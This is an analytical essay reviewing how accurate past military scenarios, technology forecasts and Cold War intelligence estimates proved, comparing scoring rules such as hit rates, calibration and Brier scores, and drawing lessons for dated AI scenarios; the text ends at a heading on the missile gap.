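# How accurate military scenarios of future war have been, and what this means for AI scenarios

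## What scenarios of future war claim, and how they can be checked

A scenario of future war is a connected account, made in advance, of how a conflict could unfold. It may state a probability. Armed forces, intelligence agencies, think tanks and novelists have produced such scenarios for well over a century. Many of the dates they set have passed, so anyone can now compare the scenarios with what happened. This comparison matters outside military history because researchers have begun to publish dated scenarios about artificial intelligence, such as *AI 2027*, in much the same form.

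A *forecast* is narrower than a scenario: it is a claim about the future that somebody can later judge true or false, ideally with a date and a probability attached. Most scenarios contain forecasts. A story in which an army crosses a strait in 2030 in a new kind of landing craft contains separate claims about the craft, the army's intentions and the year, even if the author wouldn't call them forecasts. The time between the writing of a forecast and the date it refers to is its *time horizon*. In military work, this ranges from a few days, on the eve of an invasion, to thirty years or more.

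### Who writes about future wars, and why

Technology forecasts are the simplest of these documents. Scientists, defence research agencies and military analysts list the weapons, sensors or vehicles they expect to exist by a given year, mainly so that armed forces know what to develop and what they may have to face.

Intelligence agencies write estimates for ministers and commanders, and these do not have to be about the future. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) count any published assessment of uncertainty as an estimate, including the 2007 American judgment that Iran had already halted its nuclear weapons programme.

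A *net assessment* compares the military strength and prospects of two or more rivals, taking into account how each would act against the others. The Pentagon set up its Office of Net Assessment in 1973. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the office's first job was to give the secretary of defense an independent view of the competition with the Soviet Union, including where the United States was ahead or behind. Under *DoDD 5111.11* (2009), a Department of Defense directive on the office's duties, its purpose is to find problems and opportunities that deserve senior officials' attention. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed in March 2025 and asked for a plan to rebuild it (Breaking Defense, 2025). It later came back with a smaller budget, according to Wikipedia's entry *Office of Net Assessment*.

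Long-range official outlooks cover much more than war. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), the seventh edition of a series that began in 2003, extends to 2055. The ministry's think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, writes it for people who plan policy and equipment. The American counterpart, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, covers about the next two decades and is meant for policymakers early in each administration.

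In a *wargame*, people play opposing sides and their decisions shape the outcome. Staff colleges, military commands and think tanks run wargames to test plans and train officers. The result depends on who plays, so a single game is a poor forecast, though people often quote it as one. Novelists, some of them serving or retired officers, write about future wars to sell books and often to frighten the public into paying for defence.

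These purposes affect what the scenarios contain. A novelist needs the war to break out to have a story. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that strategic warning analysts have a reason to exaggerate threats, because that is how they get policymakers' attention.

### Timing, technology and the adversary

A scenario of future war can be wrong about when things happen, what the weapons can do, or what the other side chooses. For example, a hypothetical staff paper from 2005 in which a rival power attacks a port with two hundred pilotless boats in 2015 could be wrong in any of these ways.

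Suppose the attack comes exactly as described, but in 2025. The staff were right about the weapon and the enemy but wrong about the timing. The *pace ratio* measures this kind of error by dividing the speed of actual progress by the speed the scenario described. A ratio of 1 means progress was on schedule. Here, ten years of described progress took twenty, so the ratio is 0.5.

Now suppose that the boats never work, because they lose their radio links in the harbour, and the rival attacks in 2015 with cheap missiles. The scenario is then wrong about *technology*. Suppose instead that the boats work on time and the rival owns two hundred of them, but it never attacks and uses endless customs inspections to block trade through the port. That is an error about *adversary behaviour*, and probably a case of *mirror-imaging*, which means assuming that an adversary has the same reasoning and values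 as the analyst. The staff would have chosen a quick attack themselves, so they wrote a scenario in which the rival did.

It is useful to separate these errors because an author can be good at one matter and bad at another. Rear Admiral Chris Parry, who then ran the British centre, wrote in the foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Trends* (2007) that his team might have overestimated the pace of short-term change and underestimated the scale of long-term change. This hypothesis about timing could be true even if the team had misjudged every government.

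Technology also has two parts, the device and its use. In *RMA Update* (1994), a memorandum from the Office of the Secretary of Defense on a possible "revolution in military affairs", the director of net assessment recalled that J.F.C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart had fairly good notions of how armies could use the tank. In 1994, by contrast, most people agreed that large changes were coming but lacked a vision of the end state.

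Some claims about future war are easier to check than others. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, puts missile ranges and aircraft performance among the easiest judgments to check, and the decisions of individual leaders among the hardest. A tally of verifiable forecasts will therefore tend to overrepresent claims about hardware relative to claims about intentions. A good score on such a tally is weak evidence that the forecasters could have foreseen whether a war would start.

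### Ways of keeping score

The simplest measure is the *hit rate*, the share of forecasts judged correct under a stated rule. A great deal hangs on the rule. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee went back over thirty-six of its own assessments from 1947 onwards to see how its conclusions about communist intentions had held up. By Riehle's account the reviewers found twenty-five "proved correct", eight "not yet proved incorrect" and three wrong. With the eight undecided cases in the denominator, the hit rate is 69 per cent. Without them it is 89 per cent. The committee lacked a *resolution criterion*, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether a forecast came true. (The CIA attempted a similar sum for its own estimates in the 1950s and never arrived at a clear figure.)

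The committee's worst failures were that it completely missed the Berlin Blockade of 1948 and the North Korean attack of 1950. Each was a *missed development*, or false negative, meaning something important that happened but was not in the forecast or scenario. Neither percentage reflects these failures, because hit rates count only the predictions that were made.

Hit rates also count "almost certain" and "slightly more likely than not" in the same way. *Calibration* accounts for the difference by measuring how closely stated probabilities match how often such claims come true. If an analyst is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they put at 70 per cent should happen. But calibration is not enough by itself. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a forecaster who announces a 10 per cent chance of rain every day in a place where it rains every tenth day. The forecaster is perfectly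 calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

The *Brier score* rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For an event forecast at 70 per cent:

- if it happens, (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09
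- if it does not happen, (0 − 0.70)² = 0.49

An analyst with one of each averages 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 anybody can get by answering "50 per cent" to every question. That answer is a crude *baseline*, a simple forecast to compare the real one with. A baseline that extends the current trend is usually harder to beat.

Scores on different subjects can't be compared directly, because some questions are easier than others. The best possible forecaster of coin tosses will average 0.25, while an equally skilled forecaster of whether the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace will average about 0.07. (The example is from Friedman and Zeckhauser, who print 0.077, which is the chance of an ace and not the score.) Similarly, a forecaster who says each year that two hostile states will not go to war the next year may score very well and still give no warning when a war is coming.

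### Obstacles to a fair check

American officials grade a random sample of intelligence reports every year against a list of professional standards. Riehle notes that they leave out the standard for accuracy because accuracy is so hard to determine.

Vague wording is the most common reason that a forecast cannot be checked. The British reviewers of 1951 conceded that they had sometimes drafted "somewhat equivocally" and so allowed themselves a wide margin of error. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example "Bashar al-Assad will likely be deposed from power soon", about Syria's president. Replacing "soon" with "by 31 December 2015" would let anyone check the forecast. Assad fell in December 2024, so the dated version missed, but someone could still defend the undated one. The problem is large in real collections of forecasts. David Mandel and Alan Barnes could test the calibration of 1,943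 of the 2,897 Canadian intelligence forecasts they examined, or about two thirds.

Other claims are conditional, and they go untested if the condition never comes about. The problem is worse if nobody can tell whether it did. In March 1950 the Joint Intelligence Committee was asked when the Soviet Union would probably think itself ready to risk a major war. It replied that war was unlikely, unless Soviet leaders came to believe that their forces could overcome any resistance, or saw signs that the West was planning an attack, and in any case not before 1952. Riehle observes that this answer could have applied to the rest of the Cold War.

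Modern scenarios list signs to watch for, but these don't always make a scenario easier to check. One of the five "pathways" in the 2024 British outlook leads to a world order under strong Chinese influence, and its indicators include "Russia wins the war in Ukraine". The accompanying analysis adds that a Russian victory is not a prerequisite, so a Russian defeat would be very weak evidence against the pathway.

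A third difficulty, peculiar to warnings, is that people act on them. General Martin Herem, on taking command of the Estonian Defence Forces, reportedly told his intelligence chief, "Failure is written into your job description". Intelligence fails if it misses a coming war, but it also appears to have failed if its warning leads the army to mobilise and the enemy then backs down. A warning can also help bring about the threat it describes, if a rival sees the preparations and arms in response. The UK Ministry of Defence says its 2024 outlook is meant to highlight changes that are likely to become threats unless somebody deals with them in time, so the ministry presumably hopes that some of those threats will not appear.

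This excuse needs evidence that somebody acted to prevent the war. If nobody did and the war still did not happen, the forecaster was wrong. Even an accurate warning may not lead to action. In October 1990 American intelligence forecast that Yugoslavia's federal system would be gone within a year and that severe violence between its peoples would follow. The forecast was remarkably accurate but, Riehle reports, had little effect on American policy.

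Finally, people tend to judge forecasts by the few they remember. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, complained in 1969 that high-level readers judged the whole output by two or three estimates that had made an impression on them. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the public judges intelligence services by a handful of notorious failures. With fiction, the successes are probably remembered instead, since publishers reprint the novel that predicted the submarine and forget the dozens that predicted nothing correctly. These biases would make intelligence services look less accurate than they are and novelists more accurate. A reviewer can avoid them by starting from a complete list of forecasts, drawn up before the outcomes are known, or can at least reduce them by scoring every prediction in a document rather than only the famous ones.

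### Preparing and predicting

Many long-range outlooks say they are not predictions. The description of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends (fourth edition)* (2010) says "It does not predict the future". *Global Strategic Trends* (2014) adds that it cannot do so, and by 2024 the ministry was working from the premise that "predicting the future is impossible". The National Intelligence Council similarly disclaims any "specific prediction".

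A serious argument for the disclaimer is that even an unlikely scenario can make planners question their assumptions. Planners who never consider alternatives tend to assume a future that fits what they already believe. On this view, a scenario should be judged by whether it helped its readers cope better with what happened, even if the events it described did not occur.

But a fire drill costs little, whereas preparing for a future war can mean buying warships. The UK Ministry of Defence said in 2007 that a weapon system can take more than fifteen years to design and buy and may then serve for another twenty or thirty. It announced its 2024 outlook as "an important body of evidence" for the coming Strategic Defence Review. Thirty years earlier, US Defense Secretary William Perry had asked what a revolution in military affairs would imply for how the Pentagon allocates resources. Scenarios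 written for such readers help to move money towards some futures and away from others. Even choosing which futures to describe implies that they deserve more attention than the ones left out, and events can show whether they did.

The 2007 British edition has a table that assigns probabilities to words: "will" means above 95 per cent, "likely" above 60, "may" above 10 and "unlikely" below 10. Parry called the method "probability-based, rather than predictive" and likened it to setting the odds on several runners instead of backing one. The bands are so wide that if the edition said a hundred things "may" happen, anything from eleven to sixty of them could come true and still fit the table. But it contains more than 500 outcomes, and some are as plain as the claim that most people will live in towns by 2010. That is plenty for a test of calibration, once enough of the results are known.

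In 2014 the ministry dropped the percentages as potentially "misleading and simplistic", but it still highlighted the outcome it judged most likely for each trend. An evaluator can count how many of those outcomes occurred and compare that with how many a simple extrapolation of each trend would have got right. In 2024 the ministry listed twenty-two trends, nearly all stated as unqualified predictions, and charted them by their uncertainty and their impact on global security. Evaluators can also compare that ranking with which trends turn out to matter.

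Readers should not mark down a set of five scenarios because four did not happen, but they also should not give it credit merely because what happened fell somewhere within its range. The five pathways of 2024, for example, run from a new era of cooperation to a devastating regional war, and very few possible futures fall outside that range.

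## Lists of military technology forecasts, scored item by item

Several reviewers have checked forecasts of military technology by going down a list of predicted weapons and seeing which of them exist. The forecasts had been made ten to thirty-odd years earlier, and the share scored as correct ranged from 14 to 89 per cent. Some forecasters were surely better than others, but much of the range comes from the reviewers' rules for what counts as a success, so it is as important to examine those rules as the results.

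### Eighty-one statements about 2020

The most encouraging figures come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), written by the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020 and had Army scientists judge how true each had proved. The average score was 0.76, on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true").

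They searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 about warfare in 2020 and kept five sources: an article in *US News & World Report*, a think-tank report by Michael Vickers, a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, papers from Army After Next, an Army study project, and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. They thought Andrew Krepinevich's 1992 assessment of the "military-technical revolution" was prescient but excluded it because it set no date. They also excluded a study of Joint Vision 2020, a Pentagon outlook, because it made few specific technology predictions.

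They then split the five sources into single statements. They dropped statements that were about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, purely naval or aerial, too vague to judge, or too secret to check. They also turned conditional forecasts into flat claims, so a statement that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in some field became a statement that it would be available by 2020. After they merged duplicates, 81 statements remained.

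Kott and Perconti scored the forecasts generously. They counted a statement as entirely true if a system had reached level 8 on the Pentagon's nine-step scale of technological maturity in any technologically developed country, if a company offered it for sale, or if a force was using it, even experimentally. Level 8 means that the complete system has been built and qualified through tests. Kott and Perconti did not require wide adoption, because armies often wait for a war before they buy, and they wanted to judge the technology separately from the politics.

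Ten scientists marked the statements, all of them senior civilian employees of the US Army with doctorates and twenty to thirty years of experience. Each marked only the statements in fields they felt they knew, which produced 637 marks, at least four for every statement. On the claim that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six of the eight marks shown in the paper are full marks, one is 0.7 and one is zero. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view rather than an average, and gave extra weight to whoever knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

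The 0.76 is the average of these settled marks. The paper also has two higher figures: 66 of the 81 statements (81 per cent) scored 0.5 or more, and 72 of the 81 (89 per cent) described a line of research that had made significant advances and was still attracting investment. The second figure barely measures forecasting accuracy, since an army can fund a weapon for decades without ever getting it. On a stricter count, derived from the paper's numbers, 59 statements (73 per cent) scored above 0.5.

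### How much weight the 76 per cent can bear

Removing the caveats was harsh on authors who had hedged and turned out wrong, but it also gave full credit for statements that their authors gave at most an even chance of being right. Kott and Perconti say they had to ignore the uncertainties that O'Hanlon's book discussed at length. Nobody can therefore test how well calibrated these forecasts were.

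The forecasts were scored by 2018, before any of their target dates, and some of the Army After Next forecasts were for 2025. This probably lowered the score a little, because a weapon that was not yet available in 2018 could still arrive in time. Only the few negative forecasts, such as the claim that battery-driven battlefield vehicles would not be available, could change from right to wrong between the scoring and the target date.

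The Army also scored the list itself, which is a possible conflict of interest. Kott and Perconti conclude that long-range forecasts can guide research spending, and they ran a laboratory that does long-range research. I doubt this affected the scores much, but nobody outside the Army has repeated the exercise.

The lack of a baseline is more serious. Some of the forecasts were close to certain at the time. One was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Another was that a boring machine would produce underground facilities, although engineers had dug the Channel Tunnel with such machines by the early 1990s. A third was that satellites and "platforms like JSTARS" would track enemy forces, but the US Air Force had already flown JSTARS, a radar aircraft, in the 1991 Gulf War. A fair test would compare the forecasters with somebody who assumed that whatever existed in prototype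 in 1996 would work by 2020, and no one has tried it. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by an American grant-maker, lists the lack of a baseline among the reasons why we can learn so little from such studies, including Kott and Perconti's.

The 81 statements cover only what the five sources predicted. Kott and Perconti did not look for technologies that had appeared by 2020 but that none of the sources foresaw. They call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, and say that failing to forecast a technology is as serious as forecasting one that never appears.

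Kott and Perconti (2025) returned to the subject seven years later in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, written for the NATO Defense College. They put the accuracy at 76 per cent or better, "depending on how an accurate forecast is defined", and recommended such forecasting to NATO's research managers. Although 2020 had passed by then, the figure and the authors are the same as in 2018, so the paper should not count as a second piece of evidence.

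### O'Hanlon's marks for his own book

O'Hanlon's book supplied more of the 81 statements than any other source. In 2018 he scored it himself, by a quite different method, in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, which revisits 29 categories of technology that he had sorted in 2000 by how fast he expected each to advance. "Moderate" meant an improvement of a few per cent, or roughly 20 per cent at most. "High" meant perhaps 50 to 100 per cent. "Revolutionary" meant that forces would be able to do important things on the battlefield that they could not attempt before.

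He had written the book to argue against the fashionable view that military technology in general was about to advance as fast as computers. He expected revolutionary change only in computer hardware and software. His revised ratings compare with the originals as follows.

| Rating in 2000 | Categories | Same in 2018 | Lowered | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
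| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 0 | 2 |

He kept 19 of the 29 ratings, a hit rate of 66 per cent, and gave himself an A-minus. He kept none of the eight "high" ratings. Chemical sensors, biological sensors, radio and laser communications, radio-frequency weapons, nonlethal weapons and biological weapons all advanced more slowly than he had expected, and robotics advanced faster.

A baseline forecast that rated every category "moderate" in 2000 would have matched 24 of the 2018 ratings, or 83 per cent, comfortably more than O'Hanlon did. But it would have entirely missed the changes that mattered most, in computers and robotics. If each error counts by the number of steps between the two ratings, O'Hanlon has 10 error points and the baseline has 8. If each gap is squared so that large errors count for more, as in a Brier score, O'Hanlon still has 10 but the baseline has 14. Which forecast is better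 therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a revolution than to expect a modest improvement that doesn't come.

O'Hanlon acknowledges that many of his "moderate" ratings held because most of the ships and aircraft that would dominate inventories in 2020, such as the F-35 fighter and the *Virginia*-class submarine, were already in research or prototype in 2000. He thinks it "almost too grandiose" to call his statements about them predictions. Other ratings held because of physical limits. No electromagnetic wave gets more than 100 to 200 metres through water, so new sensors have not made the oceans transparent, although some enthusiasts had expected them to.

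His explanation for robotics is more useful to other forecasters. He had examined technologies one at a time, but the progress in drones came from combining several of them, as small, cheap processors went into many kinds of machine. No study of engines or sensors in 2000 would have shown that wars after September 2001 would give the American military urgent reasons to use drones, to search for al-Qaida and to strike from aircraft it was willing to lose.

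One of O'Hanlon's negative forecasts, about tanks, deserved more attention than it got. Army After Next had described light, fast ground vehicles that would rely on sensors and manoeuvre instead of heavy armour to survive. O'Hanlon found no trend in engines or armour to support this, and predicted that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s. Versions of both claims are among Kott and Perconti's 81 statements, where each counts the same as the one about the boring machine. The Army spent billions on a programme for light networked vehicles, the Future Combat Systems, before the Pentagon cancelled it in 2009. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, says the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology was decades away. An army can evidently act on a wrong forecast even when three-quarters of its forecasts are right.

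### Developments that nobody listed

O'Hanlon's table does not count his worst miss, because cyber vulnerability was not one of his 29 categories. He foresaw that computers would improve, but not how vulnerable they would make the forces that relied on them. He thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the whole period.

An older review, *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (Lyons, Chait and Willcox, 2008), shows how counting missed developments affects the score. STAR21 was a study that the National Research Council finished for the US Army in 1992, with detailed technology forecasts about fifteen years ahead and a survey of research trends over thirty years or more. At the request of the Army's chief scientist, Lyons, Chait and Willcox interviewed the Army's most senior scientists about how the predictions had turned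 out, and sorted 104 topics into five groups: about right, underestimated, overestimated, wrong, and missed altogether.

About a quarter were right. Another quarter or so had progressed more slowly than forecast, roughly two dozen were wrong, and just under a quarter were missing from the forecasts. Very few had gone faster than predicted, among them computer memories and optoelectronics. The scientists gave the study a C. (Army employees are evidently capable of marking an Army forecast severely, which is some reassurance about Kott and Perconti's panel.)

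Excluding the missed topics raises the share that was right from a quarter to about a third. Neither figure is very firm, because a reviewer can always add more missed developments to the list. Some of the omissions were also only partial, since small drones and satellite navigation appear in other volumes of STAR21. The largest omissions, which are hard to dispute, were the World Wide Web, the spread of wireless communication and the number of personal computers that would soon be on the internet.

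Many of the other omissions came from a wrong idea of the enemy. STAR21 described ground-based radar for detecting aircraft and missiles, but by 2008 the Army wanted radar that could find roadside bombs. STAR21 also missed the use of robots to deal with such bombs and to enter caves. The engineers could have judged every component correctly and still have described the wrong equipment, because they did not know that the Army would spend the 2000s fighting insurgents. O'Hanlon likewise admits that he had little success predicting which wars would be fought, or where.

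The 2008 reviewers themselves estimated that the electromagnetic gun, which fires a projectile with electric current instead of explosive, was still about twenty years away, but that the artillery version might be in service by 2025 if the demonstrations succeeded. The US Army had fielded no such gun by 2025.

### Information and physical technology

Several of these reviewers found that forecasts about computers and sensors were more accurate than forecasts about guns and vehicles. Kott and Perconti divided their statements into seven categories. Sensing averaged 0.95, cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, command and control 0.81, weapons that strike targets out of sight 0.75, protection 0.67, platforms 0.66, and weapons aimed directly at a visible target 0.50. The 38 statements about information averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical effects averaged 0.65. If the two groups were equally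 easy to forecast, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in 200 trials. If a score of exactly 0.5 counts as a failure, the chance rises to about one in 30.

The same gap appears in a much older and more famous list. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel of eight to judge them. The panel judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication to be right, against 50 per cent or less in each of the eight other fields, including defence. The forecasts it rated highest included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Those near the bottom included human hibernation, nuclear explosives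 for mining, and a cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence.

Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because steady trends in cost and capability were already visible in 1967 and continued. This is plausible, and it would mean the computing forecasts did well mostly because they extrapolated trends. Kott and Perconti are more cautious and call the reasons "far from obvious".

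The wording of the statements may account for part of the gap. Some of the physical statements are very exacting, for example that an airframe will be able to lift a light combat vehicle with its crew inside and carry it at up to 200 kilometres an hour for more than 1,500 kilometres. Many of the information statements are much looser, for example that essential battlefield data will be collected into a "digital warehouse". Two pairs of physical statements also contradict each other, because the five sources disagreed. In one pair, one source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, and another predicted none on any ground or air platform. At least one statement in each pair had to lose marks, but two statements out of 43 are too few to explain the gap.

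O'Hanlon's ratings show the opposite pattern. He kept 13 of his 18 ratings for platforms and weapons (72 per cent), but only 6 of his 11 for sensors, computers and communications (55 per cent). The results differ because he mostly predicted slow change in physical technology, whereas Kott and Perconti's sources mostly predicted new devices. Forecasters can predict ships, engines and explosives quite well if they expect little change, but they get exciting new vehicles and guns wrong.

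Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others, but this advantage also shrinks when missed developments are counted. The most important omissions in STAR21 were in computing and communications, and O'Hanlon's was in cyber security. Forecasters who named a specific information technology were usually right that it would come, but did not foresee how people would use it once everybody had it.

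### Counting the date

All the results so far concern whether a technology had arrived by some year. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) used a stricter rule, under which a forecast is right only if the event happens within 30 per cent of the time horizon either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 has a horizon of ten years, so it is right if the event occurs between 1997 and 2003. For a twenty-year forecast, the window is six years either side.

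By this rule, about 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more. The long forecasts failed because events came too late, too early or not at all. A window too narrow in years does not explain the failures, since the window widens with the horizon. Kott and Perconti's rule has no penalty for events that come early. The 14 per cent figure is weak evidence about horizons of twenty to thirty years, because Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers.

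A follow-up from the same consultancy, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, found a long-range hit rate more than twice the earlier figure. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the same 30 per cent rule to 423 forecasts of ten years or more on technology, population, the economy and other subjects. The hit rate was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at eleven to twenty, and 37 per cent beyond that, so accuracy did not fall with distance in this sample. Technology forecasts alone reached 37 per cent. The choice of documents must greatly affect the hit rate.

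Mullins compared the forecasts with a random guess, which would be right 21 per cent of the time, and concluded that every forecasting method did better. The statistical test does not support this conclusion, because it shows only that no method did significantly worse than guessing. Forecasts from panels of experts were right 17 per cent of the time, less often than the guess. The baseline is also doubtful, because it assumes that events are equally likely to fall anywhere in a 59-year span. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, found the baseline unconvincing and advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

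Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it, and Mullins found the same. But a reviewer can measure the error in a date only if the event has happened, so Mullins's comparison included the 236 forecasts in the sample that had a date of occurrence and left out the other 187. Many of the 187 were presumably population or economic figures that turned out differently. If a predicted weapon still does not exist, however, the forecast was too early by an unknown number of years. Leaving such cases out makes forecasters look less prone to predicting events too early than they were.

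Fye and colleagues also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Mullins's data do not support the claim about experts, since only 19 of 58 expert forecasts came true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts that extrapolated measured trends. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single document, a 1964 RAND report, and some of its items are hard to interpret. For example, it is unclear what new weapon was meant by the forecast that soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, because the bazooka had been in service since 1942.

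### One drone, several verdicts

Vickers wrote in 1996, and O'Hanlon soon afterwards, that by 2020 drones would do a range of jobs, including delivering weapons. The United States was firing missiles from Predator drones over Afghanistan by the end of 2001. Vickers was right under Kott and Perconti's rule, because armed drones existed by 2020, but wrong under the 30 per cent rule. A 24-year horizon gives a window from about 2013 to 2027, and the event came more than a decade before that window. The STAR21 reviewers would probably have put the forecast under "underestimated". If it is read as a claim about the date of first use, its pace ratio is nearly 5, because it allowed 24 years for something that took five.

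The 30 per cent rule is unfair to Vickers, because he was describing the world of 2020, not predicting the year of the first drone strike. Open Philanthropy makes the same complaint about Mullins's study, which treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first occur. Yet a defence ministry that expected to face armed drones in 2020 but faced them in 2001 would have had a real problem, which Kott and Perconti's rule would not show.

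How reviewers combine their opinions can matter as much as the rule about dates. Albright's panel rated forecasts from 1 ("bingo") through 2 ("okay") and 3 ("not yet") to 5 ("what were they thinking?"), and a forecast passed only if its average was 2 or lower. If seven judges said "okay" and one said "not yet", the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. Kott and Perconti went with the prevailing view, so they would normally have passed it.

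| Review | Forecasts | What counted as success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about 2020 | Tested, sold or used anywhere by the time of marking; partial credit | 76% |
| O'Hanlon | 29 categories, 2000–2020 | Same rating for pace of change in 2018 as in 2000 | 66% |
| Albright | 100 innovations, 1967–2000 | Average panel mark of "okay" or better | about 45% |
| Mullins | 423 forecasts of ten years or more | Within 30% of the horizon either side | 36% |
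| Lyons and colleagues | 104 topics from 1992 | "About right", with missed topics in the total | about 25% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts of eleven years or more | Within 30% of the horizon either side | 14% |

The reviews scored different forecasts under different rules, so this table can't be read as a ranking of forecasters. Two of the reviews covered O'Hanlon's book, but Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the authors they reviewed and gave no separate figure for it. Two also covered *The Year 2000*. Mullins could verify 32 forecasts from it and found 12 of them right, or 38 per cent. That is close to Albright's 45 per cent, although the two did not score the same set of forecasts.

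Kahn and Wiener also wrote in that book that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Luke Muehlhauser, who examined the forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2017, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive by 2000. They offered odds of up to five to one, or 83 per cent, on a separate list of "less likely" innovations, so he reasons that they must have thought the main hundred likelier still. If he is right, they were badly overconfident under every scoring rule above except perhaps the one that credits a promising line of research, which gives 89 per cent.

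Kott and Perconti's question is sensible for somebody deciding which fields of research to fund, and the answer is fairly encouraging. People who follow military technology can name many of the devices that will exist in twenty or thirty years. The result is not evidence about when those devices will arrive. Where reviewers recorded the direction of the errors and included failed forecasts, forecasters had mostly expected too much of the technologies they named. O'Hanlon lowered seven ratings and raised three, and in STAR21 the overestimates far outnumbered the underestimates. The large surprises in the other direction came from combinations of technologies, such as armed drones and the internet, which were often missing from the lists.

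## Estimates of an adversary's forces compared with later knowledge

An intelligence estimate of an adversary's forces, like a forecast of military technology, has to cover what engineers will be able to build. It also has to cover how many weapons a secretive government will choose to build and what it wants them for. American estimates of Soviet forces are probably the best ones to check. From 1950, the US intelligence agencies produced joint papers called National Intelligence Estimates, with dissenting agencies' views in footnotes. Many of these papers are now public, and so are some Soviet documents that show what the forces were like.

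### The validity studies of 1955–1962

The CIA's Office of National Estimates, which Sherman Kent ran with Abbot Smith as his deputy, wrote the estimates and was the first to review them systematically. From 1952 the office wrote a "postmortem" on selected estimates, which listed gaps in the information but did not assess whether the judgments were right. In 1955 the committee of agency heads that approved the estimates added a second review, the "validity study". When an estimate was due for revision, each contributing agency sent in a critique of the old version, and the Board of National Estimates summarized the critiques in a page or two. By 1962 about 150 such studies had covered more than 200 estimates.

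The reviewers used roughly three verdicts: a judgment was valid, it was flawed, or it was too early to tell. They gave no percentages, and no common rule for choosing between the verdicts has turned up in the declassified files. Most of the studies found the main conclusions sound. The agencies were marking their own work, and they were sometimes generous. When an estimate of Soviet science missed several specific advances, the reviewers replied that intelligence does not expect to predict such things. They could also be severe. A 1957 study found that an estimate on Algeria was wrong in its most important judgment, a "somewhat better than even chance" of a settlement within a year. (One miss at odds barely above 50 per cent is hardly an error at all, so this was probably too severe.)

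In 1958 Smith reviewed all the estimates on the Soviet Union since 1950, more than eighty of them. He thought that by far the greater number of their judgments were sound, but he called three errors "truly serious":

- The estimators did not foresee the changes in Soviet policy after Stalin's death in 1953, and for a long time did not even recognise them.
- They gave no hint that upheavals like those of late 1956 in Eastern Europe were possible.
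- They did not foresee the Soviet intervention in the Middle East in late 1955.

All three were missed political developments. Smith attributed the most important errors to "resistance to the idea that change and development would occur".

The programme lapsed around 1962. Kent later wrote that his office was dismayed at not having done "a more convincing job" and relieved when the committee let the studies peter out. Smith, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), argued that a full score was impossible and would be worthless anyway. It would require checking at least 25,000 judgments, many of them conditional or impossible to verify. Most of the rest were so easy that a 95 per cent hit rate would mean no more than a professional baseball team's average against amateurs. He also didn't see how to mark an estimate that an event would "probably" happen, which in his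 office meant a chance of about 60 or 65 per cent, or whether to call it 60 per cent wrong if the event did not happen.

A test of calibration avoids this last problem because it scores many such judgments together. The objection about easy questions is stronger, and it is a reason to select the important judgments before scoring them. Errors in timing were also hard to score. The CIA's *1967's Estimative Record*, written in 1972, asks how wrong an estimate is if a weapon arrives a year earlier or later than forecast, and admits that its answers are subjective.

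Kent concluded from the validity studies that his office had made some significant estimates, both good and bad, of things it could count or date, such as economic growth and the arrival of new weapons, but had been much less successful with "less tangible things". Estimates of missile numbers should therefore have been among the easier ones.

### The missile gap

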